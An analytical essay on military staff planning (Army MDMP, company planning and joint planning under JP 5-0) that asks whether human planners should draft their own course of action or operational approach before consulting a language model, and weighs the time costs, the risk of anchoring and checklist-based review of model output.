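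Suppose an order sends a battalion across the north bridge at 0400, and at midnight scouts report that the bridge is down. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* describes five steps:

1. The staff compares the situation with the order and notices the difference.
2. The commander and staff work out what decision the change requires.
3. They develop a new COA from the mission, the commander's intent, the current positions of units and limits such as fuel.
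4. They check that the COA is feasible, suitable and acceptable, then adjust artillery, supply and the other supporting efforts to match.
5. They issue a short order that changes the original one.

The staff usually looks for one acceptable COA and does not write criteria or compare alternatives. Much of the analysis happens in people's heads.

In this process, the existing order serves as the human draft. The staff who wrote it know why the crossing was in the north and what depended on it, and should have noted likely changes and possible responses during planning. They can judge a model's suggestion against that knowledge, so another independent draft would add little. This advantage is much weaker if the staff took most of the original order from a model and never worked out the reasons behind it.

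An existing order can also keep the staff attached to the old plan. Planners may spend an hour looking for a way to repair the north crossing when it would be better to cross in the south. When the situation has changed that much, a model given the mission and current positions, but not the old plan, may suggest useful alternatives.

### What hurried staffs leave out

Hurried staffs often skip parts of the planning process. Garcia's 1993 Staff College thesis, *The Requirement for an Abbreviated Military Decision-Making Process in Doctrine*, cites a team that watched a battalion and its parent brigade through two missions in a training exercise. The staffs skipped steps instead of spending less time on each. The commander, executive officer and operations officer typically developed a single plan, sometimes without adequate knowledge of the enemy.

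Garcia then reviewed trainers' reports on 13 battalions and five brigades that trained at the National Training Center in California between 1989 and 1992. The staffs developed more than one course of action 45 per cent of the time and war-gamed 29 per cent of the time. One brigade produced its order in two hours, which is all the staff time a six-hour operation allows. It had not war-gamed the plan, and it gave the order orally without map graphics.

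These percentages are rough because the trainers wrote their comments without a standard form and Garcia classified them himself. The reports also can't show whether more war-gaming would have won more battles. But they do suggest that practice helps, since one battalion used more than 55 per cent of the available time for its own planning in its first battle and 32 per cent in its sixth.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's 2015 handbook warns against omitting steps, and its foreword reports a significant loss over the previous decade in units' ability to plan in detail. As a trainer at the National Training Center, King watched 34 majors and other field-grade officers lead planning. In *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018), he reports that staffs often skipped COA comparison and frequently developed or analysed only one complete COA, sometimes because they had run out of time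 but often because they were exhausted.

In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the MDMP, describes staffs that instead habitually produce the COA their commander has directed "with two throwaways".

Staffs already tend to drop the war game, and requiring a full human draft could make this worse, because drafting would probably take up the war game's time. Starting from a model's course of action might free time for the war game, but only if the commander insists on holding it.

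King also describes a kind of quick human draft that offers little protection. While the rest of the staff briefs its mission analysis, the operations planners are often drawing their own units on the map, regardless of where the intelligence section expects the enemy to be. They are drafting before they see a model's answer, but also before they understand the problem. Even a ten-minute sketch should wait until the planners have at least a rough picture of the enemy.

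### One hour for a company

A company has no staff in the usual sense, so its commander does most of the planning. In the Army paper *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, Perez (2025) argues that Army courses rarely prepare junior leaders for this. Students usually get four to eight hours to plan, but a tired lieutenant in the field may have one or two.

The paper follows a fictional captain whose mechanised infantry company must move in three hours. The one-third rule gives him one hour:

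- 5 minutes to confirm the mission and send a warning order
- 25 minutes to make a tentative plan
- 20 minutes to complete it with his subordinates
- 10 minutes to issue the order

In his warning order, the captain tells the company that he expects to advance with two platoons in front and one behind. The company has practised this formation as a "play", as in American football, so its platoons know their places and which drills to rehearse. He has therefore committed to a rough plan within five minutes, before any software could influence it.

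The captain's platoon leaders share the thinking. One works out what the enemy will most likely do, another works out the most dangerous thing it could do, and a third updates the terrain analysis. Perez also suggests turning the map upside down to see the ground from the enemy's side, which takes seconds and may help a tired planner notice something new.

The captain is an invented example, and the paper gives no results from real companies. Committing early to a formation also means the platoons may spend half an hour rehearsing the wrong drill before the captain finds out that the formation is wrong for the ground. Perez advises leaders to use the shortened method only when they have to.

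### Four ways to plan without a full draft

No one appears to have compared these options in an experiment. The times in the table are estimates for a staff that has already prepared its tools.

| Option | Staff time | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's sketch, then the model's COA | 10 min, plus the comparison | The commander knows this kind of mission | Officers may hesitate to challenge the commander |
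| Plan prepared earlier | 5–10 min to check its assumptions | The mission matches one the unit has rehearsed | The situation may have changed |
| Model criticises the staff's plan | About 5 min to read and sort its points | The staff already has a COA | It may not suggest a better concept |
| Model's COA, after fixed checks | 10–15 min | No prepared plan fits and nobody present has relevant experience | The checks miss faults that aren't on the list |

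The commander's sketch is the best default at six hours, and another officer can run the model while the commander prepares it. At three hours, there may be no time to compare two courses of action properly. The sketch should then become the plan, and any time left for the model is better spent having it criticize that plan.

**A plan prepared earlier** is a human draft the unit wrote when it had time to think. It is the strongest option for a familiar mission, as long as someone checks that its assumptions still hold. For example, a relief plan that depends on a working port will fail if the earthquake has destroyed the port. A model could have helped write the plan months earlier, because the staff would have had time to check and rehearse it.

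**Using the model only as a critic** keeps the staff from anchoring on the model's course of action, because the staff has already chosen its own. The U.S. Marine Corps gives its red teams, groups that challenge a plan from outside, several techniques that would also work as prompts. In a premortem, which the brigade staff at Fort Leavenworth also ran, the team imagines that the plan has failed and works backwards to find out why. In a key assumptions check, the team questions what the planners have taken for granted.

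On the Marine timeline, the model could review the plan between the decision at 1:30 and the finished order at 3:00, without delaying anyone. The staff should ask for the five most serious problems in no more than 200 words, which takes about a minute to read. After the decision, only a serious fault justifies reopening the plan. If the list includes tanks running out of fuel on the far bank, a logistics officer can check that quickly. The staff may have no time to act on a suggestion to change the main effort.

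**Accepting the model's COA after fixed checks** is the riskiest option, but sometimes a reasonable one. A unit should write the list before the crisis, as the Marines do for their staff estimates, and give each check to a particular officer. For an attack across a river, the list might be:

- Does the plan accomplish the mission within the unit's boundaries?
- Can the bridges and roads carry the heaviest vehicles?
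- Do the distances, speeds and fuel work out on the unit's own figures?
- Does the plan use the latest reports of the enemy's positions?
- Is there a reserve, and a point at which the commander can still call off the attack?

The officers should answer these questions with maps, tables and ordinary software, because the model could repeat its mistake if asked to check its own work. If the officers work at the same time, five checks may take little longer than one. Suppose 30 in 100 of the model's COAs have a serious fault, as the weaker tool in the Air Force's second DASH experiment might suggest, and the checks catch two-thirds of them. Ten faulty COAs in 100 would still go forward. If only three in 100 were faulty, one would still go forward. The two-thirds figure is an assumption, and a checklist probably catches unusual faults less often than familiar ones.

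### When to drop the human draft

A staff should drop its separate draft when a rehearsed plan fits the mission or when it is only adjusting an order it wrote itself, because in both cases it already has a human plan. It can also drop the draft when nobody present has the experience to write a useful one, provided that the model has done well on similar missions in exercises and the commander can easily reverse the decision. For example, a commander can easily move a supply point back but may be unable to bring a battalion's tanks back across a river.

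The enemy's next move can also leave no time for a draft, but the commander should count the time it takes to use the model. Loading it, waiting for an answer and running the checks could easily take longer than a ten-minute sketch.

The Marine Corps Association's *Planning the Battalion Attack* ranks planning methods by the time they need. Deliberate planning takes the longest, followed by the rapid method of the Marine expeditionary units, a team quickly settling on one course of action and war-gaming it, and a commander deciding alone. A unit under fire has the least time and should use its rehearsed drills and its commander's judgement, without consulting the model.

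With a little more time than that, the commander can still write one sentence before opening the model's answer, such as "2nd Battalion takes the north bridge, if it will carry tanks". This takes less than a minute, and the staff can then see which assumption to check first.

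## Is the answer different in joint planning?

The case for drafting first is stronger in joint planning, mainly because joint staffs already have to write a suitable draft before they develop courses of action (COAs). Drafting first usually takes little time compared with months of planning, and the time it takes is still modest in a crisis with three days' warning. A bad early draft from a model can also do more damage, because many headquarters plan at the same time and may all build on it. This argument rests on doctrine and illustrative arithmetic, since nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares staff-first and model-first drafting in joint headquarters.

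### The process in JP 5-0

The combatant commands are at the top of joint planning. They run US military operations in a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or for a function, such as transport. Joint Publication 5-0 (JP 5-0), *Joint Planning*, sets out their method. The current edition dates from December 2020, but the name of a file linked from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, suggests that the Joint Staff has since issued at least one change. Outsiders cannot easily check for a newer edition because the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Electronic Library* keeps the full list of publications behind a military log-in.

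The *Executive Summary* of JP 5-0 lists seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis and wargaming, COA comparison, COA approval, and plan or order development. These match the Army's military decision-making process (MDMP) almost one for one. The differences lie in what surrounds the steps:

| | Army MDMP | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An order from the headquarters above | Strategic guidance, which may leave the real problem unstated |
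| Work on the broad concept | Part of mission analysis, often brief | Operational design, a method with nine parts |
| Who reviews the result | The unit's commander | The combatant commander, the Joint Staff, the defence secretary and sometimes the President |
| Who else is planning | Subordinate units | Other combatant commands, the services, subordinate commands, allies and civilian departments |
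| Time available | Hours or days | Often months, but days or less in a crisis |

Crisis planning uses the same seven steps. According to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, staffs may do them at the same time to plan faster, and supporting commands often plan alongside the command they support. They also repeat the steps from COA analysis on as new missions arrive.

Joint doctrine does not bind a commander completely. Since January 2019, the Joint Chiefs have described it as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount. A commander can therefore order staff to draft a plan before consulting a language model, or let them start with a model's draft, without waiting for new doctrine.

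### Operational design comes before the COAs

Operational design is the part of joint planning in which a staff works out what the problem is before it decides what to do. The staff studies its guidance, the political situation and the area of operations. It then defines the problem, lists its assumptions and develops broad alternatives for solving it, which together make up the operational approach. Finally, it identifies the decisions that leaders will face, refines the approach and writes guidance for the detailed planning.

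Suppose a combatant command has to protect an ally's island. One operational approach might be to put troops on the island before an attack, and another might be to sink the invasion fleet at sea. A course of action (COA) would add the units, dates, bases and supplies. The operational approach is therefore the natural part for people to draft without the model. Of the five points where an Army staff could write its own draft, this is most like the one where people write the concept and the model fills in the plan.

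The problem statement may matter even more than the approach. In JP 5-0, the Joint Chiefs call it a hypothesis about causes and warn that relatively minor differences in it can produce substantially different plans. If planners define the island's problem as a possible invasion, they will think of missiles and mines, but if they define it as the risk that the ally gives in to a blockade without a battle, they will think of convoys, stockpiles and diplomacy. A staff that starts with a model's problem statement has accepted a large part of the plan before discussing any COA.

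The Joint Chiefs also tell planners to ask what problem they need to solve, because the strategic guidance may not name the root cause. Planners should also ask who is best suited to deal with it, which may be a civilian department. A model given the guidance and asked for a military COA will probably supply one, so the wording of the request decides who should act. People can make the same mistake, as the strategists at the Army War College did when they and their model both left out Taiwan.

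As in the MDMP, a model can first collect facts, such as those about ports, airfields, treaties and forces, during the first three parts of design. The planners then write their own problem statement, main assumptions and operational approach before reading the model's versions. The U.S. Army War College's *Campaign Planning Handbook* for the 2021 academic year has a 46-page chapter on design before its 53 pages on the seven steps, and illustrates brainstorming and mind mapping as ways to organise the work. A private ten-minute sketch would fit easily into a brainstorming or mind-mapping session.

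Planners keep most of the benefit of consulting a model early if they write down their own view first. There is a reasonable case for consulting it early, because design is supposed to widen the staff's view and a model may know more than any planner in the room about the region's economy or politics. Operations officers may also overlook a non-military option that a model would mention if asked for one.

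### What the draft costs in time

Army staffs that draft first add a task to a crowded schedule. Joint staffs have to write an operational approach anyway, so drafting first mostly changes when they open the model's answer. The times below are illustrative, and the first row repeats the Army example used earlier:

| Planning situation | Staff time | Human draft | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
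| Army unit, 24 hours' warning | 8 hours | One COA, 30 minutes | 6% |
| Joint crisis, 72 hours' warning | 24 hours | Operational approach, 1 hour | 4% |
| Contingency plan, six months | About 1,040 working hours | Operational approach, one 8-hour day | Under 1% |

A contingency plan prepares for a crisis that has not happened, so outside events generally don't set its timetable. If planning takes six months, a command could spend a week on its own approach, about 4 per cent of that time, without a serious delay.

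Drafting first may still use scarce time, because the approach needs the judgement of a combatant commander, who has little time to spare. Bringing in specialists from subordinate commands also takes them from other work. If the commander's only free hour is next Thursday, the staff may prefer to bring a polished model draft to the meeting instead of three rough human ones. It would be better to spend the first few minutes of that hour asking the commander for a problem statement, and then discuss the drafts.

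### How an early draft spreads

In a brigade, a bad draft mainly misleads one staff until the order goes out, but a joint draft reaches more staffs, and sooner. Joint Staff J7's *Introduction and Course Overview*, a set of slides for generals and admirals preparing to lead joint forces, shows land, air, maritime and special operations commands below a combatant command, which may also have a joint task force. Before a crisis, one combatant commander has "coordinating authority" for a particular problem, which is the power to consult other commands and bring their planning together. In a crisis, one commander becomes the supported commander for planning, and the others plan in support.

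Suppose the supported command sends the other commands a language model's concept for landing on an island's west coast. The maritime command starts planning the ships, the air command allots fighters to protect them, and the transport command counts the aircraft and tankers. By the time an intelligence officer reports that mines block the western approaches, each command's plan contains hundreds of details that make sense only if the landing is in the west.

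A human planner's bad idea could spread in the same way. A model's draft is more dangerous mainly because it can look finished before anyone has checked it. In an hour, people will produce a page of notes that other headquarters can see is provisional. A model can write a concept, a timetable and a page of tasks for each subordinate command in that time, and a busy component staff may reasonably treat them as settled.

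The wasted labour also grows with the number of headquarters. If seven other headquarters each have six planners working on a flawed concept for four hours, they lose 168 person-hours. Having ten planners spend an hour writing their own approach takes 10 person-hours, so it would break even if it lowered the chance of sharing such a concept by about 6 percentage points (10 ÷ 168). The brigade's sealed run needed a fall of about 10 points. The experiments on volunteers suggested a fall of 4 to 6 points, so the joint case is close to break-even on labour alone. The staffing figures are invented, and the case would be much stronger if a flawed concept reached 20 headquarters.

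A shared draft also weakens a useful check. If the air and maritime commands separately conclude that an operation is feasible, their agreement is good evidence that it is, but weaker evidence if both began with the same model's figures. Giving every headquarters the same model could have a similar effect even if nobody shares a draft.

The usual argument for sharing early is that subordinate headquarters need time to plan. General Douglas MacArthur's DOWNFALL plan for invading Japan, issued in May 1945, shows one way to give them that time. According to the U.S. Army War College, the 25-page document divided the invasion into two successive operations, OLYMPIC and CORONET. The cover letter described it as a "general guide" that was not meant to restrict subordinate headquarters as they developed their final plans. They could begin work but still had to think through the details themselves.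 Japan surrendered before either landing, so the plan was never tested.

A command could similarly share its operational approach, keep the model's detailed draft within the core planning team until the commander has approved the approach, and mark which parts came from a model. Under joint doctrine, reports assessing an operation should already cite all their sources. Extending this practice to shared drafts would take little effort, though people may still anchor on a labeled plan.

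### The options that civilian leaders see

Combatant commands also plan so that the President and the defence secretary have a choice. They first offer broad military options, then develop courses of action that set out likely costs (including casualties), risks, timetable, resources needed and probability of success. The staff is supposed to revise this work through repeated discussion with civilian leaders.

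If a model's draft has shaped every option, the leaders are less likely than the staff to notice what is missing, because they see only the options that were kept. An official may also discuss one of these options with an ally before detailed planning is finished, which would make it diplomatically awkward to drop.

The probability of success needs special care because the research on anchoring is strongest for numbers. A model can supply a figure such as 70 per cent without a sound basis for it. Officers who have to brief the probability should each write down their own estimate before they see the model's. This takes a minute or two, even in a crisis.

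Joint planning has more reviewers than the MDMP, which offers some protection because each review is another chance to find a mistake. The Joint Staff has a separate instruction on managing and reviewing campaign and contingency plans. But reviewers who start from the finished options face the same difficulty as any staff that starts from a model's plan. Reviews would protect better if the staff submitted its original operational approach with the options, so that leaders could ask why the staff had moved away from it.

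### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent claim

The best-known attempt to bring language models into joint planning is Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon organisation that buys commercial technology for military use. DIU announced the prototype contract on 5 March 2025 and chose Scale AI to lead it. Scale AI also makes Donovan, the tool used in the Army War College's games. DefenseScoop (2025) reported from the announcement that Scale AI would supply applications built on AI agents, Anduril its Lattice software and Microsoft its language model technology. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive the system first.

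DIU said Thunderforge would be used for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes it as a prototype meant to speed up large-scale planning. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate war games and "refine proposed courses of action". That wording does not specify whether a person or a model proposes the courses of action first, so Thunderforge could support either staff-first or model-first drafting.

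AI may also be more useful to joint planners for handling logistics data than for proposing courses of action. The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* (2025), citing Breaking Defense, suggests that AI's greatest advantage may be in the mundane work of collecting and analysing this data. Software that does this well would save time without giving planners an answer to anchor on.

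The only published figure for the time saved comes from the seller, Scale AI. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an undated advertisement on Defense One's website, the company claims that AI agents can cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent. It offers planning staffs an e-book and promises real-world results from Thunderforge at the two commands.

Scale AI's advertisement doesn't identify the planning task, the number of staffs or the baseline. It also omits whether the time includes loading data and checking answers, and whether people or the model drafted first. DIU's announcement came at the start of the project, so it couldn't have included these details. The figure is therefore a vendor's claim, and public information doesn't show how much of it is true.

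It is also unclear what "36% faster" means. For a job that normally takes 24 hours, a 36 per cent cut in time would save about 8 hours 40 minutes, while a 36 per cent increase in speed would save about 6 hours 20 minutes. If the figure covered only COA development, which would take 4 hours 48 minutes of the 24 hours on the Army's percentages, a 36 per cent cut would save about 1 hour 45 minutes. Each of these savings is longer than the hour that people might need to draft an operational approach. A command that achieved any of them would have time to draft first, unless the saving came from skipping the human draft.

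### A crisis with 72 hours to go

Suppose a combatant command has 72 hours to get ready to evacuate 4,000 US citizens from a foreign capital. The one-third rule would give the command 24 hours to plan and leave 48 for everyone else.

That rule belongs to the Army, and joint doctrine does not appear to adopt it. The planning principles in JP 5-0 describe joint planning as "time constrained" but do not divide the time between headquarters. A fixed split would suit joint work poorly, because subordinate commands plan alongside the combatant command, and ships or aircraft may need to leave before the order is complete. The split is still useful for showing what a draft costs. This timetable applies the Army's percentages to the 24 hours and places the draft within mission analysis:

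| Hours after notice | Work |
|---|---|
| 0:00–4:00 | Alert subordinate commands and the embassy. Collect facts, with the model's help, on airfields, ports, roads and available forces |
| 4:00–5:00 | Planners write their own problem statement and operational approach while an operator runs the model out of their sight |
| 5:00–6:00 | Compare the two, then the commander settles the approach |
| 6:00–7:12 | Finish mission analysis and share the approach with other headquarters and the Joint Staff |
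| 7:12–12:00 | Develop COAs |
| 12:00–19:12 | War-game and compare the COAs, consult civilian leaders and get a decision |
| 19:12–24:00 | Write and issue the order |

If loading, running and checking the model took half an hour, the human draft would add only the other half-hour to the work, or about 2 per cent of staff time. If civilian leaders needed six of the 24 hours for their decision, that half-hour would be about 3 per cent of the remaining 18.

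The planners might decide to secure the airport and fly everyone to a neighbouring country, while the model proposes an evacuation by sea. Comparing the two could reveal that the first plan depends on the airport staying open and the second on 4,000 people being able to reach the port. Both plans might also miss that the embassy could immediately start getting people onto commercial flights, while there are any. The ambassador directs most US government staff in the country, apart from forces under a combatant commander, so planners need the embassy's view before they treat the evacuation as a purely military problem.

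If the command had instead shared the model's plan in the first hour, ships would have started moving towards the port, and the embassy might have told people to go there. If the staff then discovered at hour 12 that a sunken vessel blocked the harbour, ships travelling at 15 knots could have covered 165 nautical miles on the wrong plan. Some early movement is unavoidable in a crisis, so the better first orders are ones that suit several approaches, such as loading supplies or moving ships to a point within reach of both the port and the airport.

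If the command already has a contingency plan for the evacuation, the staff can spend the hour checking that plan's assumptions instead. Joint doctrine suggests that commands also keep a "transition book", a short guide to the options for a likely crisis. If a model writes that book and nobody works through the options beforehand, the crisis team will start from the model's ideas even if it doesn't consult the model until hour five.
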